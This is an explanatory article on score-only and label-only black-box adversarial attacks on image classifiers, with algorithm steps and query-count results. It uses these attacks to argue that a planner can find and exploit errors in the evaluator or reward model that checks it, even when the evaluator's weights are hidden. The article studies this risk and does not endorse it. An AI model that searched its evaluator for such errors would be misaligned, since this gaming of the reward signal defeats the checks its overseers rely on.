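# Score-only black-box attacks as a model of optimizers that see only evaluator outputs

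## What is a score-only attack, and how does a planner resemble one?

A score-only attack is a way of finding inputs that a machine-learning model misjudges, using only the numerical scores the model returns. The attacker submits an input, reads the scores, alters the input and submits it again. Most papers call these attacks "score-based". They are a type of black-box attack, in which the attacker cannot look inside the model. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, trace the subject to two papers from 2013 and 2014. Most of the experiments since then have used image classifiers.

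The attacks are of interest outside computer security because some AI systems choose what to do in much the same way. A planner is a system that generates options and uses an evaluator's output to select among them. An evaluator is any function, learned or programmed, that takes an option and returns a score or a verdict. Examples are a network that predicts how much people will like an answer and a simulator that computes how far a robot would walk. An evaluator error is an option whose score is much higher than its true quality. Since about 2017, people who attack classifiers have been measuring something close to how easily a planner would land on such an error.

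### One image, 150,528 numbers

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of VGG-19, an image classifier that might correctly recognise a tiger cat in a photograph but label the same photograph a bus after a slight, specific change to the pixels. VGG-19 takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so an input is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. For each input, the network returns 1,000 scores, one per class of object, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The classifier is the evaluator here, and a query consists of submitting a picture and reading the output.

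The altered cat is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model misjudges it although its true class stays the same. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to the original input, as measured by a norm. Under the L-infinity norm, the size of a change is its largest single entry. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) sets the budget at 0.05 in this norm. If each number in the input runs from 0 to 1, each may change by up to a twentieth of that range, and all 150,528 may change at once. Under the L2 norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can be the same size as a tiny change to all of them.

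Then there is the gradient. For each input number it contains a slope: how fast a chosen score rises when that number rises. Some invented figures show why attackers prize it. Suppose every slope of the "bus" score has size 0.0001, some upward and some downward. Moving one number by 0.05 shifts the score by 0.000005, which is nothing. But an attacker who knows the sign of every slope can move each number in the direction that helps, and then the shifts add up to about 0.75, on a score that runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who moves every number by the same 0.05 in random directions gets mostly cancellation, and typically ends up about 0.002 higher or lower. (A real network's slopes change along the way, so the sum is only roughly right.)

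The same arithmetic suggests that long inputs are easier to attack than short ones, since more small shifts can add up. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested image datasets with a wide range of input sizes and found that adversarial examples did become easier to construct as the number of dimensions grew. They leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry and the data or how people build neural networks.

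### What one query returns

Attackers differ in how much they can see, and it helps to picture the possibilities as a ladder.

The white-box attack gives the attacker the most access, because the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. One backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 slopes. The attacker can run a separate copy of the model instead of using the owner's.

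At the next level of access down, a query returns the full list of scores but no slopes. This is the score-based or score-only setting. Ilyas and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to supply any input and receive the predicted probability of every class. An attacker could still measure the slopes one at a time, by nudging a number up, then down, and comparing the two scores, but a single gradient would then take 301,056 queries. Practical attacks use far fewer. They rely on zeroth-order methods, which optimize using only function values, often by estimating a gradient from a few of them.

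Many commercial services return less than the full list of class scores. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, it returned at most ten classes per picture, with "confidence scores" that did not sum to one.

A decision-based attack sees only the model's final label, such as "tiger cat", without any scores. With 1,000 classes, one label carries at most about ten bits of information, and usually much less, because the label stays the same across a wide range of similar pictures. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of photo-tagging apps, which show users the tags that were applied but not how close other tags came.

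The least informative kind of query compares two inputs and returns a single bit indicating which has the better value. That bit may be wrong. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) study this case in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, with people or language models making the comparisons. In the model they consider most realistic, a comparison of two nearly equal options is close to a coin flip.

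The ladder is not strict at the bottom. The result of a comparison can change when a picture changes too little to alter its label, so one bit of comparison is sometimes more useful than a label. A higher rung also doesn't always have a better published attack. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 164 attacks and found only one designed specifically for services that return the top few scores. They built a stronger one, but it still performed worse than an attack that uses only labels. Since the top score comes with the top label, that gap can only reflect how little researchers have worked on this setting.

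An attacker may also start with data or with a surrogate, a model that imitates the evaluator and that the attacker can examine or differentiate in its place. Suya and colleagues therefore classify attacks by the attacker's starting data as well as by the feedback each query returns. The plain score-only attacker starts with neither data nor a surrogate.

### Any wrong answer, or one in particular

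An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. For the tiger cat, any of 999 classes will do, and the attacker takes whichever comes first. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, so if the target is "bus", "lynx" is a failure.

In the formulation that Li and colleagues review, the untargeted attacker minimizes the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. The search lowers the score of "tiger cat" until another class scores higher. The targeted attacker minimizes the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target, so the search has to raise the score of "bus" above all the others.

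A planner pushes one score upwards, which makes it more like a targeted attack, where the wrong class is fixed in advance, than an untargeted one, where any wrong class will do. An evaluator can score a plan too high or too low, but the planner discards plans with low scores, so its search has to find errors that make a plan look better than it is. On images, targeted attacks can take many more queries. In the ImageNet comparison in *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020), three earlier attacks reached 100% success with over 1,000 queries in the untargeted case and over 10,000 in the targeted case.

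Figures for targeted attacks may still overstate a planner's difficulty. Getting a classifier to label a cat as a bus is hard partly because the score for "bus" must also exceed the scores of 998 other classes, and an evaluator with a single output has no such competing classes. One of the commercial services that Ilyas and colleagues describe, a detector of indecent pictures, returns just one probability. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

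### The planner's loop

The simplest planner proposes an option, submits it to the evaluator, and keeps it if the score beats the best so far. It repeats this until time runs out, then carries out the option it has kept.

The proposal distribution is the distribution from which a search draws its next option or change. In best-of-n, the planner draws n options independently and keeps the one with the highest score, so no score influences any later draw. In adaptive search, earlier scores determine what the search tries next. Random search, one of the simplest adaptive methods, repeatedly proposes a random change to the current option and keeps the change if the score improves.

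Attackers use random search too. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. The attacker starts with an image x, draws a random direction u, and queries the model at x + μu, where μ is the step size. The loss is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, which for a correctly classified image is the true class's lead over its closest competitor. If the loss has fallen, x + μu becomes the current image; otherwise, the attacker keeps x. A planner that uses random search follows the same procedure, except that it changes a plan instead of an image and keeps the change if the score has risen.

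Suppose a warehouse robot has to load a van, and a trained network predicts what share of the parcels will arrive intact under a given loading plan. The robot's planner swaps two parcels in the plan, reads the new prediction, and keeps the swap if the prediction went up. After thousands of swaps, it may have found an excellent plan, or it may have found one that puts glassware under paving stones, in an arrangement unlike anything in the network's training data, for which the network still predicts that 99% of the parcels will arrive intact.

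| In the attack | In the planner | In the van |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Evaluator | Network that predicts intact parcels |
| Chosen wrong class | "Good" | A high prediction |
| Original image | Starting plan | First loading order |
| Change to the pixels | Edit to the plan | Swapping two parcels |
| Query limit | Search effort | Number of loading plans scored |
| Adversarial example | Evaluator error | Glassware under paving stones, rated 99% |
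| Perturbation budget | No fixed counterpart | Any order that fits in the van |

The budget in the last row keeps an image attack inconspicuous, and it also lets the researcher assume that the true class has stayed the same, so a new label must be a mistake. A planner has no such limit and may replace the whole plan, so a higher score may mean that the new plan really is better. To count evaluator errors in a planner's output, someone has to measure true quality separately. Unlike an ordinary planner, the attacker is also looking for mistakes on purpose.

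The row on query limits also leaves out a difference, which favours the planner. An attacker on a commercial service pays for each query and may hit a rate limit or arouse suspicion. A million queries cost $2,400 at the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for one service. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who has the model on their own hardware, with its parameters encrypted in a secure enclave. That attacker cannot see the weights but can query without limit. A planner with a built-in evaluator is in nearly the same position, limited only by computing time.

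### The inference to be tested

If crude search using only scores reliably finds errors in a trained model, then hiding an evaluator's internals from a planner does not prevent the planner from finding the evaluator's errors.

The claim matters because developers often rely on one model to train or check another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that this fails if the main system exploits the models meant to train or check it. For a main system trained against a learned reward model, which is an evaluator that supplies the training signal, the essay rates the system's ability to exploit the evaluator as medium and its incentive as high. A developer might hope to reduce that ability by hiding the evaluator's weights from the main system. Early image attacks give some reason to doubt that this helps much. In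 *ZOO* (2017), an untargeted attack using only scores succeeded in 88.9% of cases on a large ImageNet classifier, compared with 100% for a white-box attack.

But this is an argument by analogy. Experiments that attack image classifiers don't test planners. Applying their results to planners assumes that plan evaluators have errors similar to those of image classifiers, and that a planner can propose plans that trigger those errors.

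Two quantities from the attack literature bear on the inference: the number of queries an attack needs and the share of attempts that succeed. In the image experiments, an attempt is one starting picture, and the nearest equivalent for a planner is one planning problem. Either figure can mislead without the other. An attack might always succeed but need a billion queries, or it might fail on most pictures but need only fifty queries on the others. Averages also hide how much success varies from one example to the next, and Suya and colleagues complain that published evaluations tend to ignore this variation.

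Ilyas and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images using full scores and randomly chosen targets. They succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. An evaluator that takes ten milliseconds per plan would process that many queries in about two minutes. If attacks needed a billion queries, they would take almost four months, and hiding the weights would be a real protection against most planners.

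## How do attacks find errors using scores but no gradients?

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues typically needed 11,550 queries. At two queries per slope, that is enough to measure fewer than 6,000 slopes, but an image may contain 150,528 numbers, each with its own slope. The attack still succeeded on nearly every image. Some score-only attacks use so few queries by estimating the gradient very roughly and stepping along the estimate. Others try random changes and keep any that help, without estimating the gradient.

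In the formulas, x is the current picture and S(x) is the number the attacker computes from the returned scores and tries to raise. In a targeted attack, S can be the logarithm of the target class's score. In an untargeted attack, it can be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score, so the attack succeeds once S is above zero.

### One slope at a time

The attack in *ZOO* (the name is short for zeroth-order optimization) measures slopes directly. For the i-th number in the picture, the estimate is

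slope ≈ [S(x + h·eᵢ) − S(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is a picture of zeros with a single one in position i, and h is a tiny step, 0.0001 in the experiments.

The main experiment used the classifier Inception v3, which takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. Estimating one complete gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. ZOO therefore uses coordinate descent. The attacker picks 128 numbers at random, measures only their slopes, changes those numbers right away and then picks another 128.

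Two further tricks made this workable on large pictures. The attacker works with logarithms of the scores, because a trained network usually gives one class nearly all the probability. A rise in the target's score from 0.0006% to 0.0012% is negligible in absolute terms, but the logarithm changes enough for the search to follow. The attacker also searches for a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the whole picture, which cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072.

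The attack still needed many queries. It achieved an 88.9% untargeted success rate on ImageNet with a limit of 192,000 slope measurements per picture. At two queries per slope, that is about 384,000 queries, which took around 20 minutes. The changes to the pictures were about three times as large in the L2 norm as those of the white-box attack, but still too faint to see.

One targeted attack in the same paper succeeded even though the target class started with a very low score. Inception v3 correctly labelled a picture of a bagel with 97.0% confidence and gave the target class, "grand piano", 0.0006%. A 32-by-32 pattern had already failed to produce any wrong label for this picture. The targeted attack enlarged the pattern to 64 and then 128 pixels a side during the search, and concentrated on the pixels where earlier changes had been largest. "Grand piano" became the top class at step 15,227,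 after roughly 3.9 million queries, but the attack failed without the growing pattern.

### Many numbers at once

Ilyas and colleagues (2018) changed all the numbers together. Their estimator comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimizing without gradients. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, write it as

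ĝ = (1/q) · Σₖ [S(x + ηuₖ) − S(x − ηuₖ)] / 2η · uₖ

The attacker draws q random directions, u₁ to u_q, each an image of noise from a normal distribution. For each direction, the attacker makes two queries, one with a small amount of the noise added to the input (η sets how much) and one with the same amount subtracted. The direction is then weighted in proportion to the first score minus the second, so its weight is negative if subtracting the noise gives the higher score. The gradient estimate ĝ is the average of the weighted directions.

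This works because, close to x, the bracket divided by 2η is about u·g, the sum over all positions of the noise times the true slope. The formula multiplies that sum by u again, which at position i gives uᵢ² times the slope at i, plus terms that mix the noise at i with the noise at other positions. Since the noise values are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the mixed terms average to zero and uᵢ² averages to one. The estimate therefore averages to about the true slope at every position at once.

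It is also extremely noisy. With 50 directions and 150,528 numbers, ĝ typically points about 89 degrees away from the true gradient, only one degree better than a direction at right angles to it, which would be useless. The attacker then uses just the signs:

x ← Π(x + α · sign(ĝ))

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls back any number that has moved beyond the perturbation budget. If all the true slopes have the same size, the attacker gets about 50.7% of the signs right. Over 150,528 numbers, that is over a thousand more correct signs than chance would give, so each step makes a little progress, and the attacker can take many steps.

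This kind of attacker doesn't need fully accurate gradient estimates. *ZOO* makes this point about its own estimates, noting that an earlier white-box attack works using only the signs of the gradient.

### Carrying information over

NES discards each gradient estimate after one step. The image and its gradient hardly change between steps, so the attacker uses new queries to learn much the same thing again.

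Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry built their next attack, called Bandits, on that observation. (In machine learning, a bandit problem is one where the learner sees only the payoff of the choice it made.) The attacker keeps a running estimate v of the gradient. Chen and colleagues give the update as

v ← v + h · [S(x + η(v + ζu)) − S(x + η(v − ζu))] / (ηζ) · u

and then the picture moves by the signs of v, as in NES. The constant ζ sets how far the attacker strays from the running estimate to explore, and h now sets how fast the estimate changes. The two queries test whether v would be better with some of the random direction u mixed in or with some of it taken out. The attacker corrects v accordingly and carries it into the next step, so a lesson from the first step still counts at the hundredth.

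Bandits also exploits the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar slopes. The attacker can divide the picture into square tiles and give every pixel in a tile the same noise. With tiles of 4 by 4 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 9,408 unknowns instead of 150,528.

Both savings depend on knowing in advance that the evaluator's gradient changes slowly and that adjacent inputs affect its score in similar ways, but neither requires access to its weights.

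### Keeping whatever helps

SimBA (2019) works without estimating the gradient. The attacker has a list of perpendicular directions, such as single pixels or wave patterns of different frequencies. At each step, the attacker picks an unused direction and adds a fixed amount of it to the input. If the score improves, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries subtracting the same amount, and moves on if that doesn't help either.

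Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out a drawback of SimBA's simplicity in *Square Attack*. Because the directions are at right angles to each other, no later step can undo an earlier one. A change that looked good at step 5 may be wasteful by step 500, but it still counts toward the limit on total change. In their tests, SimBA's success rate stopped rising once the total change reached that limit.

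Their own attack is also a random search, with a particular proposal distribution. It tries to lower the margin L, which is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and is negative when the classifier is wrong. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each stripe's red, green and blue values by +ε or −ε at random, where ε is the perturbation budget in the L-infinity norm. It then repeats the following loop.

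1. Take the side length of the square from a fixed schedule.
2. Place a square of that size at a random position in the picture. For each colour, choose at random whether to add 2ε or subtract 2ε throughout the square.
3. Cut back any number that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range of a valid picture.
4. Query the classifier and compute the margin L.
5. If L is lower than the best so far, keep the new picture. Otherwise, return to the old one.
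6. Stop if the classifier is now wrong or the queries have run out.

The second step uses 2ε, twice the budget, because every number starts ε above or below its original value. Adding 2ε to a number at −ε moves it to +ε. Adding 2ε to a number already at +ε takes it past the limit, so the third step returns it to +ε. Every number is therefore always at one edge of its allowed range, except in pixels close to pure black or pure white. The attacker uses the entire budget from the first query and chooses only the direction of each change.

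The squares shrink as the search goes on, so early steps make coarse changes and later ones refine them. With a limit of 10,000 queries and images of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. The width drops to 35 pixels after 10 steps, 18 after 200, and 3 after 8,000. The square shape also suits convolutional networks, the most common kind of image classifier at the time. These networks process an image through small square filters, and a solid square of changed pixels fills more of those filters than the same number of scattered pixels would.

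Each step uses one query, and the attacker never estimates a gradient. The attacker learns nothing from a rejected square that helps it choose the next one.

### How few queries it took

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers, with at most 10,000 queries per image and ε = 0.05. They compared it with Bandits and with SignHunter, an attack that searches for the signs of the gradient by flipping them in blocks, starting with large blocks. Each table cell gives the share of images on which the attack failed, then the average and median number of queries.

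| Classifier | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.4%; average 957, median 218 | 1.0%; average 471, median 95 | 0.3%; average 197, median 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4%; average 727, median 136 | 0.1%; average 129, median 39 | 0.0%; average 73, median 11 |
| VGG-16 | 2.0%; average 394, median 36 | 0.3%; average 95, median 43 | 0.0%; average 31, median 1 |

A median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the random stripes alone were enough for at least half the pictures, so no search was needed.

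The average query counts include only the pictures on which an attack succeeded, so an attack that fails on the hard pictures seems to need fewer queries than it does. If each failure on Inception v3 is counted as 10,000 queries, the limit per picture, the average rises from 957 to about 1,260 for Bandits and from 197 to about 230 for Square Attack.

That correction is small because both attacks nearly always succeed. Under an L2 budget on Inception v3, it reverses the order of SimBA and Square Attack. SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the pictures and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the pictures where Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

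A change of 0.05 is also large enough to see. At ε = 4/255 (about 0.016), where changes become imperceptible, the attack's average on Inception v3 rose to 1,013 queries and its failure rate to 5.4%. On ResNet-50, it averaged 652 queries and still failed only 0.3% of the time.

The supplement to the paper has the targeted results, which are closer to a planner's task. The margin turned out to be a poor guide here. With a thousand classes, the target's strongest competitor keeps changing during the search, and the changes that push down one competitor tend to cancel those that pushed down the last. The authors switched to the cross-entropy loss,

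L = −f_t + log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

where f_t is the target's score and the sum runs over all the classes, so that every competitor counts at every step.

With randomly chosen targets and a limit of 100,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on all 1,000 pictures on Inception v3. Its median was 2,859 queries, about a quarter of the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues had reported a year earlier with the same limit. Its average was 4,584, about 23 times the average for untargeted attacks. Bandits averaged 25,341 queries and failed on 7.5% of the pictures. At ten milliseconds per evaluation, 4,584 queries take 46 seconds.

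The targeted attack did much worse under the L2 budget, where Square Attack failed on 33.5% of 200 pictures despite a limit of 60,000 queries, and Bandits failed on 24.5%. The classifiers had no defence. The claim that score-only attacks nearly always succeed therefore holds only for particular budgets, and it is best supported for untargeted attacks in the L-infinity norm.

### A robust model and a masked one

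All the classifiers in those tests had ordinary training. Adversarial training instead generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a well-known adversarially trained network, which Madry and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. They allowed changes of up to 0.3, six times the ImageNet budget, and ran the attack 50 times on each picture with 20,000 queries per run, for a total of up to a million queries per picture.

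After Square Attack, which uses only scores, the network still labelled 88.25% of the digits correctly. The best white-box attack on record, which had access to the weights and gradients and no limit on computation, reduced accuracy to 88.13%, 0.12 percentage points lower. On a second robust network, trained with a method called TRADES, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack.

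These results suggest that the search stopped because there was little left to find. If hidden gradients had been the obstacle, an attacker who could read them should have done much better. (Neither figure proves that the remaining digits are safe, since a better attack might exist.)

A network can also resist white-box attacks because of gradient masking, which means its gradients are of little use to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby. For example, the score surface may be flat or jagged close to the original picture, so the local slopes don't indicate a drop a little further away.

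Square Attack, which uses only scores, found more errors than a white-box attack on Madry and colleagues' MNIST networks when the budget limited the L2 norm of the change. The white-box attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the gradient and pulls the picture back whenever it leaves the budget. With an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD left 36.0% of the digits correctly labelled after 100 random starts per digit, while Square Attack left 2.4% after a single run of at most 10,000 queries.

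The other score-only attacks were less successful. Bandits left 32.4%, which is hardly better than PGD, while SimBA left 75.8% and SignHunter 94.9%. The result for Bandits makes some sense, because estimating slopes from small changes is misleading on the same surfaces where computing them exactly is. Square Attack compares scores across large jumps, so it can find the drop beyond the flat part. Its advantage came from how it moves through the space of pictures, since the other score-only attacks had the same access to scores.

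The same pattern appeared in a defence that averages a classifier's outputs over random points around the picture. The defended ImageNet classifier kept 76.1% accuracy against PGD but only 0.4% against Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, accuracy was 88.4% against PGD and 15.8% against Square Attack.

These tests suggest that hiding an evaluator's weights from a planner would not be enough to stop the planner from finding the evaluator's errors. A crude search using only scores failed against robust models, but it succeeded against models whose gradients mislead even someone who has the weights. Those gradients are, if anything, better hidden than gradients that are merely withheld.

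But this robustness was largely limited to the kind of change used in training. The same family of networks kept 88% accuracy when attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3, the limit used in training, but only 2.4% when attacks had an L2 budget of 2.5. That L2 budget is enough to turn six pixels from black to white, which the per-pixel limit forbids.

### Current and robust models

The attacks above and their headline figures date from 2017 to 2020, and the classifiers are older. More recent work has rerun the attacks and applied them to other models.

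*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), which proposes a defence that distorts the returned scores, reports baseline attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a budget of 0.05 and the usual limit of 10,000 queries. NES succeeded on 99.34% of the pictures with 1,406 queries on average, Bandits on 99.6% with 428, SignHunter on 100% with 314, and Square Attack on 100% with 74. Square Attack's average nearly matches the 73 reported in 2019, but the Bandits average is well below the earlier 727 and SignHunter's is well above the earlier 129, so a published query count can change by a factor of two or more when somebody else runs the attack.

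NES and Square Attack were also tested on a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 numbers instead of ImageNet's 150,528. NES needed 347 queries, about a quarter of its ImageNet average, while Square Attack needed 115, more than on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because the networks differ as well as the pictures, but it fits how the methods work. NES estimates a gradient, and the estimate gets noisier with every extra number in the input, whereas Square Attack uses one query to test a square, however large the picture is.

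ResNet-50 was already an old design when these tests took place. Chen and colleagues tested a broader set of eleven classifiers, including four vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and two MLP-Mixers, another type of network. On unaltered pictures, the eleven averaged about 89% accuracy.

One attack uses a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The attacker finds the partly noisy image that the model would turn into the original photograph, then has the model remove the noise again in five steps. Between steps, the attacker runs a score-only attack, such as NES, on the model's compressed internal version of the picture, using the classifier's scores for the decoded result. The next denoising step blends the changes into the picture as natural-looking texture. The attack makes six rounds of queries with at most 60 or 120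 in each, for a total of at most 360 or 720.

The most effective of the six attacks adapted this way was ZO-signSGD, a close relative of NES. It compares the score after each random step with the current picture's score, whereas NES compares it with the score after the opposite step. ZO-signSGD reduced average accuracy to 21.3% with 360 queries and 12.1% with 720. In a separate test on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, average accuracy fell from 53.9% with 180 queries to 22.4% with 360 and 7.4% with 1,440.

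A variant also steers the generator towards whichever wrong class the classifier currently ranks highest, which takes one extra query per step. This variant reduced average accuracy to 6.1%. Newer architectures were somewhat harder to attack, but none of the eleven classifiers stayed above 12.0%. That figure was for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, compared with 5.3% for ResNet-50.

Square Attack did much worse in this setting than on raw pixels. With 720 queries and no steering, it reduced accuracy to 24.1%, and SimBA reduced it to 70.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each query changes. The best attacks altered every number in the compressed picture at once, while the weaker ones altered a patch or a single number. Squares are good proposals for pixels because neighbouring pixels are related and many networks process images in square patches, but they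 evidently lose some of that advantage in a representation where one number can affect a whole region. Predicting how fast a planner finds errors would therefore require knowing how its proposals fit its evaluator, not just the query count of the best image attack.

The same paper compares score access with access to a surrogate model. The strongest rival attack made its adversarial examples on a similar classifier, with full access to that classifier's gradients, and then tried them on the target. It left average accuracy at 17.7%, higher than the score-only attack did with a few hundred scores from the target itself.

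These accuracies can't be compared with Square Attack's, because the diffusion-guided attack has no pixel budget. An altered photograph may no longer show its original object, so some of the new labels may be right. Chen and colleagues report that the changes mainly affect fine textures, such as a licence plate or the ground, but they acknowledge that steering towards another class can bring in features of that class. They also measure realism with a standard statistic, the Fréchet inception distance, on which lower is better. The original pictures scored 57.8, those from the unsteered attack 59.6, and those from the attack steered at full strength 67.4. This statistic compares whole collections of pictures, so it doesn't test whether each one still shows its original object.

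With that caution, their results on robust models are the most relevant to planners. They attacked four adversarially trained networks of the Inception family, which averaged 83.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The unsteered attack reduced average accuracy to 15.5% with 360 queries and 9.6% with 720, and steering reduced it to 5.5%. The adversarially trained networks were no more resistant than the ordinary ones.

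That seems to contradict the MNIST result, where adversarial training stopped the search, but the budget is again the likely explanation. Training against small pixel changes protects a network against those changes, but an attacker who may repaint the texture of a whole scene is not limited to them. A planner isn't either, since it may propose any plan it can generate. An evaluator would have to be robust across everything the planner might propose to stop its search the way the MNIST network stopped Square Attack.

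## What if the evaluator returns only a verdict or a comparison?

Every attack so far has needed numerical scores, but many evaluators return only a verdict or a comparison. A test suite passes or fails a program, a safety check approves or rejects a plan, and a judge who compares two answers names the better one.

A bare verdict seems to give a search no direction to follow. Suppose a classifier returns only a label for an image of a tiger cat. Whether the attacker adds a little noise or subtracts it, the label is still "tiger cat". The NES estimator relies on the difference between these two results, which is always zero here. Random search also stalls, because no change counts as an improvement. The scores inside the network move with every change, but the label stays the same until another class's score overtakes that of "tiger cat".

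One label overtakes another at the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with different labels. A tiny change there can flip the label, so most decision-based attacks first move to the boundary and then take their measurements on it.

### Ten labels make a number

Suppose the attacker also has a photograph of a bus, which the classifier labels correctly. The attacker blends the two pictures, so that a blend of 0 is all cat and 1 is all bus. The label becomes "bus" somewhere in between, say at 0.3.

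The attacker queries the blend at 0.5 and gets "bus", so the change lies between 0 and 0.5. The blend at 0.25 gives "tiger cat", which leaves 0.25 to 0.5. The blend at 0.375 gives "bus", which leaves 0.25 to 0.375. Each label halves the interval, so after ten labels its width is 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about one part in a thousand. (If the label changes back and forth along the way, the search finds only one of the changes.)

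The ten labels give the attacker the distance to the boundary along one line. That distance usually changes gradually as the attacker tilts the line, so the attacker again has a number to minimize, but each measurement takes ten queries instead of one.

### Walking along the boundary

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, works without measuring any distances. It starts from a picture that already has the wrong label and gradually makes it look more like the original. In an untargeted attack, the starting picture is random noise, redrawn until its label differs from the original's. In a targeted attack, it is any picture that the classifier puts in the target class. The attacker then repeats three steps.

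1. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same.
2. Query the classifier. If the label has stopped being wrong, go back.
3. Otherwise take a small step towards the original, query again, and keep the step if the label is still wrong.

The attacker uses the share of rejected steps to set the step length. A smooth boundary looks flat from close enough, so about half of all random sideways steps land on each side of it. If far fewer than half are accepted, the steps are too long and the attacker shortens them; if half or more are accepted, it lengthens them. It adjusts the step towards the original in a similar way, and the attack ends when that step is almost zero.

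In one targeted example, the attack started from an image of a dalmatian and changed it to look more like a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the classifier still returned "dalmatian".

Running the attack until it stopped improving took far longer, about 1.2 million queries per picture on ResNet-50. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. With enough queries, the Boundary Attack used labels alone to find errors about as close to the original picture as white-box attacks found with gradients. The typical change to each number in the picture was about 0.0003 of the brightness range for the Boundary Attack, slightly less for DeepFool and about 0.0005 for another white-box attack.

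Gradient masking also hardly affected the Boundary Attack. Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, which leaves the gradients close to zero. A simple gradient attack failed completely on these networks, while the Boundary Attack needed only slightly larger changes to the images than usual on MNIST.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack wastes a query whenever it rejects a step. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses rejected steps too, because a step that crosses back over the boundary also shows which way the boundary faces.

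1. Use binary search between the current picture and the original to find a point on the boundary.
2. Draw B random directions of length one, add a small amount δ of each to that point, and query the labels.
3. Estimate which way leads deeper into the wrong class.
4. Step that way. If the label stops being wrong, halve the step until it is wrong again.

The next round's binary search brings the picture back to the boundary, nearer to the original than before. The estimate in the third step is

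ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where u_b is the b-th random direction and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. (The attack also subtracts the average of the labels, which reduces the noise when x is slightly off the boundary.)

This is close to the NES estimator, with each score difference replaced by its sign. It works because the score S, targeted or untargeted, is zero on the boundary. After a small step along u, S has the same sign as its slope along u, and the label gives that sign.

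Losing the magnitudes of the score differences matters little. If the input has d numbers and the attacker tries B directions, with B much smaller than d, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about √(B/d) with exact score differences and about √(2B/(πd)) with labels. An attacker with labels therefore needs π/2, or about 1.6, times as many directions for the same accuracy, but each direction takes one label, whereas NES uses two scores per direction. The first round uses 100 directions and later rounds use more. In the L2 version, each return to the boundary takes about 26 more labels for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

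HopSkipJump probably uses the larger share of its extra queries to get close to the original picture. It starts from a different picture and has to move toward the original, whereas a score-based attack starts at the original and stops at the first wrong label. The table gives the median L2 distance to the original ImageNet picture after a given number of queries to a ResNet-50.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
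|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 0.84, spread evenly over the picture, changes each number by about 0.002, and a distance of 10.95 changes each by about 0.028, or seven of the 255 brightness levels. Under the L-infinity norm, HopSkipJump's median untargeted change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. Its median targeted change was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, nearly twice the usual budget of 0.05.

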